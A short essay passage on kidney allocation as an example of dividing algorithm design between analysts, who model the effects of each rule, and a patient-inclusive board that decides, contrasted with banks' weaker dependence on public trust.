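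Kidney allocation also suggests a sensible division of work. The registry's analysts calculated what each rule would do, and a board that included patients decided which rule to adopt. Designers are well placed to find hidden assumptions and show who gains and loses, but they shouldn't have to decide how many extra years of life for a young patient justify a longer wait for an older one. It was easier for Robinson to find a public process to study in this field, because nobody can legally sell an organ and the system depends on donors' trust. A bank depends less on public trust, because it can still make money from the people it accepts after losing the trust of those it refuses.
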